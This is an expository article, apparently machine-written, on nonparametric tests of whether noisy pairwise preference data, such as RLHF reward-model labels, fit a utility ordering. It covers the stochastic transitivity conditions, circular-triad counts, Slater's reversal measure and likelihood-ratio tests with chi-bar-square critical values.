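# Testing whether pairwise preference data fit a utility ordering without parametric assumptions

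## What it means for noisy preferences to fit a utility ordering

Pairwise preference data consist of choices between two items, such as which of two drinks a taster liked better, which of two gambles a student would rather play, or which of two chatbot answers a contractor found more helpful. Psychologists have used such data since the 1920s, and economists, statisticians and makers of chess ratings use them too, usually to rank the items from best to worst. The choices are noisy. A person may choose differently when shown the same pair again, and two people often disagree. A single ranking may still underlie the choices, and statisticians can test whether one does without first choosing a formula for the noise.

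The question has practical weight for reward models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is meant to be higher for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a rater's mark on the better one, and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, names RLHF among the uses of pairwise data, next to psychology, chess and sports. The usual training method looks for the scores u that make the raters' choices most probable under this formula:

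P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes two assumptions. The first is that each response can be given a single score so that raters tend to prefer the higher-scoring response in any pair. The second is that the probability of a rater choosing the lower-scoring response falls along a logistic curve as the gap in scores grows. The first assumption can hold even when the second does not.

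### Labels and probabilities

An item is something raters compare; in reward modelling, it is a response to a given prompt. A label is one recorded judgement that one item of a pair is preferable to the other, and repeated labels are several labels on the same pair, from one rater or many. The comparison probability p_ij is the chance that a label on items i and j favours i, so p_ji = 1 − p_ij. The margin is the distance of p_ij from 1/2. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the margin to measure how hard a problem is, because the closer a probability is to 1/2, the more labels it takes to tell which item is more likely to be favoured.

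A utility ordering is a set of numbers u_i such that p_ij is at least 1/2 exactly when u_i is at least u_j. If such numbers exist, the item with the higher number wins at least half the time in every pair. Only the order of the numbers matters, so they don't determine how far above half its win rate is.

Take three items with p12 = 0.7, p23 = 0.8 and p13 = 0.9. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 give an ordering that fits these probabilities. Suppose we collect one independent label on each pair. The labels put 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056, and they put 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 1 over 3 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054. So the labels form a loop, called a circular triad, about 11 per cent of the time, even though a utility ordering exists.

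Labels can also fit an ordering when the underlying probabilities do not. If p13 is lowered to 0.4, no ordering fits the probabilities, since 1 tends to beat 2, 2 tends to beat 3, and 3 tends to beat 1. But with one label per pair, the labels form a loop only 36 per cent of the time and fit an ordering the other 64 per cent. The hypothesis therefore has to be about the probabilities. Labels are evidence about them, but a loop among labels does not by itself refute the hypothesis.

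### From weak transitivity to Bradley-Terry

Several conditions of increasing strength lie between requiring only that some ordering exists and requiring the full Bradley-Terry formula. If p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8, each condition restricts p13 more than the one before.

| Condition | Requirement | p13, given 0.7 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | If p_ij and p_jk are at least 1/2, so is p_ik | at least 0.5 |
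| Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) | Under the same condition, p_ik is at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk | at least 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | Under the same condition, p_ik is at least the larger of p_ij and p_jk | at least 0.8 |
| Generalised Thurstone model | p_ij = F(u_i − u_j) for a stated increasing function F | depends on F; about 0.914 for a normal curve |
| Bradley-Terry model | The log-odds of p_ij equal u_i − u_j | about 0.903 |

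*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same hierarchy. Data that satisfy the condition in one row of the table also satisfy every condition above it, but they don't always satisfy the condition in the next row down.

The condition in the WST row requires only an ordering. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that WST is necessary and sufficient for a utility ordering. It is sufficient because we can use it to construct a utility score. We say i is "at least as good as" j when p_ij is at least 1/2. Since p_ij and p_ji add up to 1, at least one of any two items is at least as good as the other, and WST makes the relation transitive. Each item's score can then be the number of other items it is at least as good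 as, which gives 2, 1 and 0 in the example.

This argument holds only when raters have compared every pair of items, and in many data sets most pairs are missing. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a line between every two items that raters compared. Suppose raters compare four items only in a ring, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, and each item beats the next with probability 0.7. No three items are all connected to each other, so no triple can violate WST. Yet no numbers satisfy u1 > u2 > u3 > u4 > u1. When pairs are missing, the analyst therefore also has to check loops of more than three items.

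Defining preference by a majority of choices goes back to H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak in 1960. In 1969, Amos Tversky made weak stochastic transitivity (WST) a hypothesis for experiments, using five options and repeated choices between them, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) recount in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. They also point out that the majority definition ignores the size of the majority, so choice probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same preference.

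That makes WST very permissive. If p12 and p23 are both 0.95, WST is content with p13 = 0.51. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, use this case to argue that WST is too weak to be a good predictive model, and they favour MST, which would demand at least 0.95. Their count of the possibilities shows how much MST adds. When all the probabilities differ, WST allows six rankings by size of p12, p23 and p13, and MST removes two of them. With five items fewer than one in seventeen of the rankings that WST allows survive. (Their version of MST is a hair stricter than the one in the table, since p_ik must exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal, but they note that no finite data set can tell the two versions apart.)

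He and Natenzon also prove that a chooser satisfies MST exactly when the probability of choosing i over j is an increasing function of (u_i − u_j) / d(i, j), where d is a distance between the items that obeys the triangle inequality. For a given utility gap, a larger distance makes the comparison harder and moves the probability closer to 1/2. For example, two drafts of one answer that differ by a single error are easy to rank, while a terse answer and a discursive one may be hard to rank even if the gap in quality is the same.

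SST does not allow this. As Rastogi and colleagues state it, if item i ranks above item j, then i must do at least as well as j against every opponent. A 1969 perceptual experiment by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, violates this condition. Inmates of a Michigan prison picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates chose the largest one 85 per cent of the time against the rectangle of similar shape and 67 per cent against the one of different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal ones. SST would require the 67 per cent to be at least 85. MST and WST hold, and area is an obvious utility. Rejecting SST or Bradley-Terry is therefore not evidence that there is no ordering.

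In the generalised Thurstone model, the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference in their utilities, through an increasing function F that satisfies F(x) = 1 − F(−x). The model implies SST because the utility gap from item 1 to item 3 is the sum of the gaps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. When neither of these is negative, their sum is at least as large as each of them, so p13 is at least as large as p12 and p23. SST does not imply the model, as an example with four items shows. The example keeps p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8, and adds p34 = 0.6, p13 = 0.85, p24 = 0.9 and p14 = 0.95. Every triple satisfies SST. Under the model, p12 > p34 would mean that the gap from 1 to 2 exceeds the gap from 3 to 4. Adding the gap from 2 to 3 to both shows that the gap from 1 to 3 would exceed the gap from 2 to 4, making p13 larger than p24. But p13 is smaller, so no choice of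 F fits these probabilities.

In practice, F is usually the normal curve or the logistic curve. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, traces the normal curve to Louis Thurstone in 1927, and the logistic curve to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 and, independently, to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Under the normal curve, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to utility gaps of 0.524 and 0.842. These gaps add up to 1.366, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.914.

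Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add, so odds multiply. The odds of item 1 being preferred to item 2 are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.333, and the odds of item 2 being preferred to item 3 are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds of item 1 being preferred to item 3 are therefore 2.333 × 4 ≈ 9.333, which gives a probability of 9.333/10.333, or about 0.903. The gap in scores between items 1 and 3 is the sum of the log-odds, 0.847 + 1.386 ≈ 2.234.

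He and Natenzon credit Duncan Luce's 1959 work with another form of the same restriction. Under Bradley-Terry, loops in the two directions must be equally likely. In the example, 0.7 × 0.8 × (1 − p13) = p13 × 0.2 × 0.3, so p13 is again 0.56/0.62, or about 0.903. This equality doesn't involve scores, so it is a natural starting point for a direct test of the formula.

Cattelan stresses that only differences between scores enter the model, so adding a constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Two raters can therefore give identical labels even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. An analyst also can't compare scores across two sets of items if nobody compared an item from one set with an item from the other.

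One reason to want tests that don't assume a formula is that 0.903 and 0.914 are so close. Even an analyst who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need roughly 3,000 labels on items 1 and 3 before the difference reached two standard errors. Choosing F from the data therefore takes many labels, and the choice is irrelevant if the question is only whether an ordering exists.

### When utility plus noise gives an ordering

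Suppose each item has a utility plus random noise, and the rater picks whichever item comes out higher. Whether the resulting choice probabilities fit a utility ordering depends on the noise.

Suppose each item's momentary value is u_i + e_i, where the noise terms e_i are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, with new draws for every label. Item i beats item j when e_j − e_i is less than u_i − u_j. The difference of two such draws has the same distribution for every pair, symmetric around zero. If F is its cumulative distribution function, then p_ij = F(u_i − u_j), which is the generalised Thurstone model. So independent, identically distributed noise implies SST, and therefore WST.

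Noise must be both independent and identically distributed to guarantee weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Suppose item A takes the values 2, 4 and 9 with equal chance, item B the values 1, 6 and 8, and item C the values 3, 5 and 7, all independently. Each item averages 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine combinations. WST fails because the shape of the noise differs between items, even though the noise is independent. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) discuss this as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox in *Predictably intransitive preferences*.

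Dependent noise can do the same. He and Natenzon show that if the noise terms are jointly normal but correlated, the probabilities still satisfy MST but may violate SST. Without normality, a random utility model can violate even WST. Suppose that a rater's ranking is 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2, each with probability one third, as in the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Item 1 beats item 2 in two of the three rankings, 2 beats 3 in two, and 3 beats 1 in two. So p12 = p23 = p31 = 2/3, and no utility ordering fits these probabilities, even though each ranking is transitive. Pooled labels from three raters who each hold a different one of these rankings would look the same.

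### Mixtures of orderings

The Condorcet case falls under a separate hypothesis, a mixture of orderings, in which each label follows some complete ranking but the ranking varies between labels or raters. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, trace both this model and WST to Block and Marschak. Regenwetter and colleagues cite Block and Marschak's theorem that comparison probabilities come from a mixture of strict rankings if and only if they come from random utilities with some joint distribution and no ties.

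A mixture of rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality, which can be tested and requires p12 + p23 − p13 to be at most 1 for any three items in any order. If 1 ranks above 2 in 90 per cent of the rankings and 2 ranks above 3 in 90 per cent, at most 20 per cent can lack at least one of these orderings, so 1 must rank above 3 in at least 80 per cent. Regenwetter and colleagues report that, for up to five items, these inequalities are also sufficient for the data to fit a mixture. With more items, other inequalities are needed too, and the full list grows to 910 for six items and 87,472 for seven.

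With p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8, the triangle inequality requires p13 to be at least 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, which happens to match the WST bound. If both probabilities are 0.6, a mixture allows p13 to be as low as 0.2, but WST still requires at least 0.5. If both are 0.9, the mixture bound rises to 0.8 while the WST bound stays at 0.5. Neither hypothesis implies the other, which is why the table has no row for the mixture.

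MST always implies the triangle inequalities, because it makes p13 at least as large as the smaller of p12 and p23, so p12 + p23 − p13 cannot exceed the larger. With up to five items, any probabilities that satisfy MST are therefore also a mixture of orderings. This no longer holds with six items, and He and Natenzon give a counterexample adapted from de Souza (1983).

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that researchers should abandon WST as a model of transitive individual preferences, because a person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can violate WST without ever holding an intransitive preference. This seems right as a point about psychology, but the objection is weaker for a reward model, which must give each response one number. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can match them, whether the rater is incoherent or changes their ranking between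 occasions.

### What a test can conclude

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst rejects only if there is strong evidence against it in the data. A false rejection, or Type I error, occurs when the analyst rejects a null hypothesis that is true. The analyst sets the maximum chance of this error in advance, often at 5 per cent. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

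Low power is a constant risk here. Suppose an analyst knows that p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8, so that WST holds exactly when p13 is at least 0.5, but p13 is really 0.4. With 20 independent labels on items 1 and 3, a 5 per cent test rejects when item 1 wins five times or fewer, which happens with probability about 0.13. In the other 87 per cent of experiments, the analyst finds no significant violation, although no utility ordering exists. A hundred labels raise the power only to about 0.62.

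Toyoda bases his test on the point that failure to reject WST is not affirmative evidence for it. Most of the literature has taken WST as the null hypothesis, so its tests could detect violations but could not establish that WST holds. To certify an ordering, the analyst has to take "WST does not hold" as the null hypothesis and reject it at a stated error rate.

Tests of either kind can be distribution-free, meaning here that the analyst assumes no function F linking utility to probability. Each p_ij can take any value between 0 and 1 until the hypothesis restricts it. Regenwetter and colleagues instead use "distribution-free" for random utility models whose joint distribution is unspecified. Such a model is a mixture of orderings, so its choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequalities.

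Distribution-free tests still require assumptions. Rastogi and colleagues describe a test for whether two populations have the same comparison probabilities. It requires essentially no assumption about what those probabilities are, but it does require every comparison to be independent of the others. Toyoda also assumes independence, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues add explicitly that the probabilities must stay fixed over time.

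Assuming independence is appealing partly because it leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. Five items make ten pairs, and one label on each pair gives 1,024 possible patterns. Regenwetter and colleagues count 1,023 free parameters if those patterns can have any probabilities, but ten if the pairs are independent. Few experiments could estimate 1,023 parameters. But independence is most plausible when a different person makes each comparison. Cattelan warns that when one person makes several, the results may well depend on one another. A test that assumes independence can then have a false rejection rate quite different from the one the analyst set.

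## What one label per pair can show

Whether a test is possible depends on which pairs the raters compared, so an analyst should check this before looking at any labels. If the raters compared item 1 with item 2 and item 2 with item 3, but never 1 with 3, the two labels can come out in four ways, and an ordering fits each of them. For example, if 1 beats 2 and 3 beats 2, any ranking with 2 at the bottom fits.

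Bradley-Terry fits just as easily. If u2 is set to 0, u1 must be the log-odds of p12 and u3 the log-odds of p32. With p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.2, the three scores are 0.847, 0 and 1.386, and the model reproduces both probabilities exactly. It also predicts that p13 is about 0.37. That prediction may be badly wrong, but no number of additional labels on the other two pairs would reveal the error.

The same thing happens whenever the comparison graph has no closed loop. We can give any item a score of 0 and work outwards along the lines, setting each new item's score from the log-odds on the line that leads to it. We never reach an item that already has a score, so the scores can't conflict. Any comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 therefore fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and any set of labels fits some ordering, so no test of either hypothesis has any power.

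Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove a matching result for comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the points margin in a basketball game. Their test statistic adds up the squared gaps between each pair's average result and the difference between the two items' fitted scores. If the graph is connected but has no loop, every gap is zero whatever the data are. K items have K − 1 free score differences, so with E compared pairs in a connected graph, the data can depart from the model in E − (K − 1) independent ways. That number is 0 for the chain of three items, 1 for a triangle, and 6 for five items with all ten pairs compared.

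A connected graph is therefore not enough for a test, because a chain of comparisons is connected but has no loop in which preferences could be inconsistent. Makur and Singh (2024) describe connectedness as a standard requirement in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) points out that n − 1 suitably chosen comparisons are enough to rank n items, and that inconsistency is possible only with further comparisons. In reward modelling, a prompt with two responses contributes one line and no loop. Records like those in Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury's *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), each with a question, two answers and one human judgement, can therefore form loops only where several records share a question.

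### Why triples are sometimes enough

When raters have compared every pair, checking triples is enough to tell whether an ordering fits the labels. Suppose the labels contain a loop of four: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. The raters have also compared A and C. If that label is C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If it is A over C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer loop can be shortened in the same way until only three items remain. So if a complete set of labels has no circular triad, it has no loops, and an ordering fits it.

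If raters compared the four items only in a ring, no three items would all be compared with one another, so a check of triples would miss the loop. Singh and Davidov state that their tests can detect a misfit if and only if the comparison graph contains an inconsistent triad. This seems too strong, because by their own count the ring has 4 − 3 = 1 way to depart from the model. If each item beats the next by one point on average, no scores can reproduce the results, since score differences around a ring must add up to zero.

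An analyst can check for longer loops without listing them by repeatedly removing any item that has lost none of its comparisons with the remaining items. If this removes every item, the order of removal fits the labels. If items remain but none can be removed, each has lost to another remaining item, and following these losses from item to item must eventually form a loop.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how common circular triads are when many pairs have no label, by counting them only among triples whose three pairs are all labelled. If each of the 435 pairs among 30 items has a 40 per cent chance of being labelled, only 6.4 per cent of the 4,060 triples are complete, but that is still about 260. The estimate is unbiased provided that the choice of pairs does not depend on how the labels turn out. It does not cover loops like the ring,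 which the paper, following earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, describes as global inconsistencies that cannot be resolved locally.

### Counting circular triads

The classical measure comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. It needs one label on every pair, and the analyst can compute it from the items' win totals alone. In a triple without a loop, exactly one item beats both others. In a circular triad, none does. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers gives the number of triples without a loop. The rest are circular:

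T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Take five items with these labels:

| Item | Preferred to | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B | 1 | 0 |

Five items make ten triples. Eight have a clear winner and the other two are loops, so T = 2. In one loop, B is preferred to C, C to E, and E to B. In the other, B is preferred to D, D to E, and E to B.

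The coefficient of consistence, ζ = 1 − T/T_max, puts the count T on a scale from 0 to 1. T_max is the largest possible number of circular triads, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five items T_max is 5, so two circular triads give ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means that the labels fit an ordering perfectly.

These formulas assume that every label picks a winner. If raters may declare ties, more patterns are inconsistent, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A preferred to C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that with four items, all four triples can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two when they are not.

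Kendall and Babington Smith's test checks whether a count is low by comparing it with the count expected from a rater who flips a coin for every pair. Three coin flips can land in eight ways, two of which form a loop, so on average a quarter of all triples would be loops. Five items have ten triples, which gives an average of 2.5 loops. The 2 in the example is therefore unremarkable, since 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of labels have two loops or fewer.

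With five items, this test cannot reject coin-flipping at the 5 per cent level, because coin flips produce a perfectly consistent set of labels in 120 of the 1,024 possible cases, or 11.7 per cent. With six items, the chance of a perfect set is 2.2 per cent, but the chance of a set with at most one loop is 5.1 per cent. Values of the coefficient ζ also can't be compared directly between different numbers of items, because coin flips give an average ζ of 0.5 with five items and about 0.09 with thirty.

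Researchers often use ζ to screen raters. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to place text beside points on a map, computes it for each participant to assess whether they can judge reliably. Random labelling is a sensible null hypothesis for screening because the concern is that a participant may be clicking at random.

Random labelling is the wrong null hypothesis for deciding whether an ordering exists, because labels can be far from random and still fit no ordering. Suppose raters compare ten items and always give the same answer for each pair. They rank the bottom seven items consistently and place them below the top three, but among the top three they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. No utility ordering fits this cycle. The labels contain only one circular triad, compared with an average of 30 under random labelling, and ζ is 0.975. The test therefore strongly rejects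 random labelling even though no ordering exists.

### Why a loop rate needs a noise level

An ordering can also exist and produce plenty of loops. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3, and each pair's label is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The labels can form a loop in two ways. Either the labels on 1 and 2 and on 2 and 3 are correct and the one on 1 and 3 is wrong, with probability p²(1 − p), or those two are wrong and the one on 1 and 3 is correct, with probability p(1 − p)². The total is

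p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)[p + (1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Pokharel and colleagues show that when the loop rate r stays constant as items are added, ζ approaches 1 − 4r. Substituting p(1 − p) for r gives (2p − 1)².

| Chance that a label is correct | Circular triads | ζ with very many items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin flips) | 25% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 24% | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 18.75% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.64 |
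| 0.95 | 4.75% | 0.81 |

Raters who are right three times out of four about a real utility ordering produce circular preferences in 18.75 per cent of triples, not far below the 25 per cent for coin flips. Sixteen items have 560 triples, so an average of 105 would be circular. Raters who always answer a given pair the same way could also produce 105 circular triples, if their preferences contain that many. The count alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish noisy raters who have a utility ordering from raters with stable preferences who have none.

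The loop rate can be higher when an ordering exists than when none does. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which p12, p23 and p31 exceed 1/2, with a negative value for any probability below 1/2. Adding the probabilities of the two possible loops gives a rate of 1/4 + xy + yz + zx. If p12 and p23 are both 0.9 and p13 is 0.51, an ordering exists, but 40 per cent of label sets form a loop. If instead each item beats the next around a loop with probability 0.55, no ordering exists, and the rate is under 26 per cent. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) excludes the first case. Under MST the rate for any triple is at most 25 per cent, so a higher rate is evidence against MST, though not against an ordering.

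A single p for every pair is of course a simplification, since items far apart in quality are usually easier to tell apart than close neighbours. Pokharel and colleagues work out what happens under a Bradley-Terry model whose items sit at equal distances on the score scale. Almost all the loops then come from near neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to n while the number of triples grows with n³, and the loop rate falls towards zero as items are added. In one of their simulations with 30 items, ζ is about 0.859, which corresponds to loops in just under 4 per cent of triples, even though a label on two adjacent items is correct only 57 per cent of the time. A low rate may therefore mean only that the items are widely spread. (In the language-model judgements they collected, the rate stayed roughly constant as items were added.)

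Counting circular triads is also a weak way to detect real loops among a few items. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten numerical results per pair, where only four items were involved in the departure from a score model. They took the majority winner of each pair, counted circular triads, and compared the count with its distribution when a score model fits. This test detected the misfit in 7.8 per cent of runs. Their own statistic, which also uses the size of each result, detected it in 81.8 per cent. The triad count discards those sizes, and noise creates so many loops across the 4,060 triples that the few real ones are hard to detect.

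### The fewest labels to reverse

Both loops in the five-item example contain the label that puts E over B. Reversing that label makes the ordering A, B, C, D, E fit every label. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, proposes measuring inconsistency by i, the smallest number of labels that need reversing. He objects that Kendall and Babington Smith give only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting in triads. In graph theory, a smallest set of labels whose removal breaks every loop is a minimum feedback arc set. Reversing the labels in such a set, instead of removing them, also leaves no loops.

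The two measures can disagree. Reversing the label between the first and fourth of six consistently ordered items creates two circular triads, one through each item in between, so ζ = 0.75 and i = 1. Suppose instead that the six items split into a top three and a bottom three, each forming a loop, and every top item beats every bottom item. There are still two circular triads and ζ is still 0.75, but i = 2 because no single reversal breaks both loops. In general, reversing one label between items k places apart in a consistent order creates k − 1 circular triads, so the triad count gives more weight to an upset between distant items. Slater's number can also be computed when pairs are missing. The ring of four has no complete triples to count, but i = 1.

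The drawback is that i is hard to compute. Finding it means finding the ordering that disagrees with the fewest labels, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orderings. A method that builds the ranking one item at a time can store results for sets of items instead of whole orderings, but the number of sets still grows from about a million for 20 items to about 10^15 for 50. The problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a label, so there is probably no algorithm that is both exact and fast in every case. Analysts with many items use approximations.

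If every label has the same chance of being correct, above one half, the ordering that attains i is the one that makes the labels most probable. But i understates the number of mistaken labels, because the analyst picks the ordering after seeing them. If coin flips decide the labels for the three pairs among three items, an average of 1.5 labels disagree with an ordering fixed in advance, but only 0.25 disagree with the best-fitting ordering. The value of i also doesn't distinguish noise from real loops, since the label for E over B may be a mistake, or most raters may really prefer E to B.

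### Pairs that raters see only once

With one label per pair, no test statistic can in general distinguish noisy choices that follow an ordering from consistent choices that don't. Suppose the sixteen items have a true ordering and each label is correct with probability 0.75. One label drawn for each pair defines a second population, whose members always choose as those labels say. Its comparison probabilities are all 0 or 1, and they will almost certainly contain loops. If the population is chosen by this random draw, an analyst who sees one label per pair from it gets data with exactly the same distribution as data from the noisy ordering. A test that rejects the noisy ordering 5 per cent of the time must therefore reject populations drawn this way 5 per cent of the time on average, although nearly all of them have no utility ordering. Loop-free labels don't prove that an ordering exists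 either, because probabilities that fit no ordering often produce them too.

An analyst can do better by making a specific prediction in advance. Suppose the analyst uses a theory to predict five loops of three items, with no pair in common, and the direction of each loop. Under any utility ordering, each predicted loop includes at least one label that goes against the ordering or falls on a tied pair, and that label has probability at most 1/2. If the labels are independent, all five loops appear with probability at most 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Seeing all five would therefore reject a utility ordering at the 5 per cent level with no further assumption about the noise. Singh and Davidov reach a similar conclusion for numerical outcomes. With at most one result per pair, their tests need either the noise variance or a set of items that the analyst already suspects.

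Reward-model data are often harder to test than a set of sixteen items with every pair labelled, because each new label may concern two responses that no rater has seen before. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies a general version of this problem. Each observation has features and a yes-or-no label, exact features never recur, and the goal is a confidence interval for the probability of a yes at a new point. For preference data, the features are the prompt and its two responses, and the probability of a yes is the comparison probability. Barber requires the interval to cover the true probability in, say, 95 per cent of cases, averaged over new points, whatever the distribution of the data.

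She proves that any such interval must also contain the new label, a 0 or a 1, at least 95 per cent of the time. If every comparison probability is 1/2, the interval must therefore contain both 0 and 1 at least 90 per cent of the time. By her formula, its average length is at least 0.95 in that case, and at least 0.90 if every probability is 0.75. The bound doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more labels would not lower it. As in the sixteen-item example, the reason is that single labels look the same whether each pair has a 0.75 chance of a yes, or three quarters of the pairs always get a yes and the rest never do.

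Labeling each pair more than once can distinguish noisy labels from fixed answers. Two independent labels on the same pair disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 if the labels are noisy, and never if each pair has a fixed answer. A hundred pairs with two labels each would give about 37 disagreements in the first case and none in the second.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show how much repetition is enough for the intervals to shrink. The number of distinct feature values that account for most of the data must be well below the square of the sample size, which is a million for 1,000 labels. If raters draw 1,000 pairs evenly from a pool of 100,000, about five repeats will occur. With a pool of a million, only about one will occur in every two samples of that size. Their method starts from a guess at the probabilities, which may come from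 any fitted model. For each value with at least two labels, it measures the squared gap between the guess and the average label, then subtracts the part expected from noise, estimated from how much that value's labels differ. The noise can't be estimated this way for a value with only one label. If the corrected gaps are small, the interval around the guess can be short, even for values that never appeared in the data.

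Without repeated labels for each pair, an analyst has to use labels from other pairs and assume something about how the pairs are related. The analyst can assume smoothness, meaning that similar pairs have similar comparison probabilities, and use labels on similar pairs in place of repeated labels. Barber notes that classical methods are valid only if the assumed degree of smoothness is right. The analyst can instead assume a structure such as Bradley-Terry, or a single error rate for all pairs. Each of these assumptions can make a test possible, but the test may then reject because the assumption is false, even though an ordering exists.

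Repeats can also come from different people. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), an augmented-reality experiment, points out that participants can each make circular choices and still agree strongly with one another if they make the same ones. One person's circular choices might be a slip, but independent slips would rarely lead most of a large group to the same circular choices. Such agreement therefore suggests that the majority preferences are themselves circular.

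## Tests that look for violations of an ordering

When raters label each pair many times, the share of labels that favour an item estimates its comparison probability. These shares may form a loop because the true probabilities do, or because one share fell on the wrong side of 1/2 by chance. The classical tests reject the null hypothesis that an ordering exists only if the shares are too far from every ordering for chance to be a good explanation. If raters have compared every pair, this null hypothesis is weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

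### The likelihood-ratio test

The standard test comes from Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*. The analyst fits the data twice, first letting each comparison probability take any value, then allowing only probabilities that satisfy WST. In the first fit, the values that make the labels most probable are the observed shares. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first fit's likelihood to the second's. It is zero if the majority preferences already fit an ordering, and it grows with the changes needed to reach one.

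To find the restricted fit, we can take one ordering at a time. Shares that agree with the ordering stay where they are, and shares that conflict with it move to 1/2, since moving them further would only make the labels less probable. If a pair has n independent labels, moving its share from x to 1/2 adds this amount to the statistic, by a formula that Toyoda also uses:

2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

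The statistic is the smallest total over all orderings. It resembles Slater's count of labels to reverse, but it weights each reversed majority according to its strength and the number of labels that support it. It is as hard to compute as Slater's count when there are many items.

Suppose raters give 100 labels on each of three pairs. They prefer A to B in 60 labels, B to C in 60, and C to A in 56. The majorities form a loop, which we can break by moving any one share to 1/2. Moving one of the 0.60 shares costs 4.03, and moving the 0.56 share costs 1.44. The closest ordering is therefore A, B, C, and the statistic is 1.44. (Strictly, C's probability of beating A has to end up just below 1/2, because A and C cannot tie if A is above B and B is above C. The difference in likelihood is negligible.)

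### Why the boundary matters

To judge whether 1.44 is large, the analyst needs to know the statistic's distribution when an ordering exists. For many likelihood-ratio tests, this is a chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum is its degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of experiments.

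That distribution applies when the null hypothesis fixes a probability at one value, so that a departure in either direction counts against it. WST only requires a probability to be on the correct side of 1/2. Suppose A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and C's probability of beating A is just below 1/2. In about half of experiments, C wins fewer than half its labels against A, no loop appears, and the statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic is the square of a normal variable. The statistic therefore follows an equal mixture of zero and a chi-square with one degree of freedom, called a chi-bar-square distribution, whose 5 per cent critical value is 2.71.

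The mixture changes with the true probabilities, even though an ordering exists in every row of this table:

| True situation | Behaviour of the statistic with many labels | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly beats B and C, and B clearly beats C | Almost always zero | 0 |
| All three pairs tied | Zero in three quarters of experiments, otherwise the smallest of three squares | 0.30 |
| A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, A and C almost tied | Zero in half of experiments, otherwise chi-square with one degree of freedom | 2.71 |

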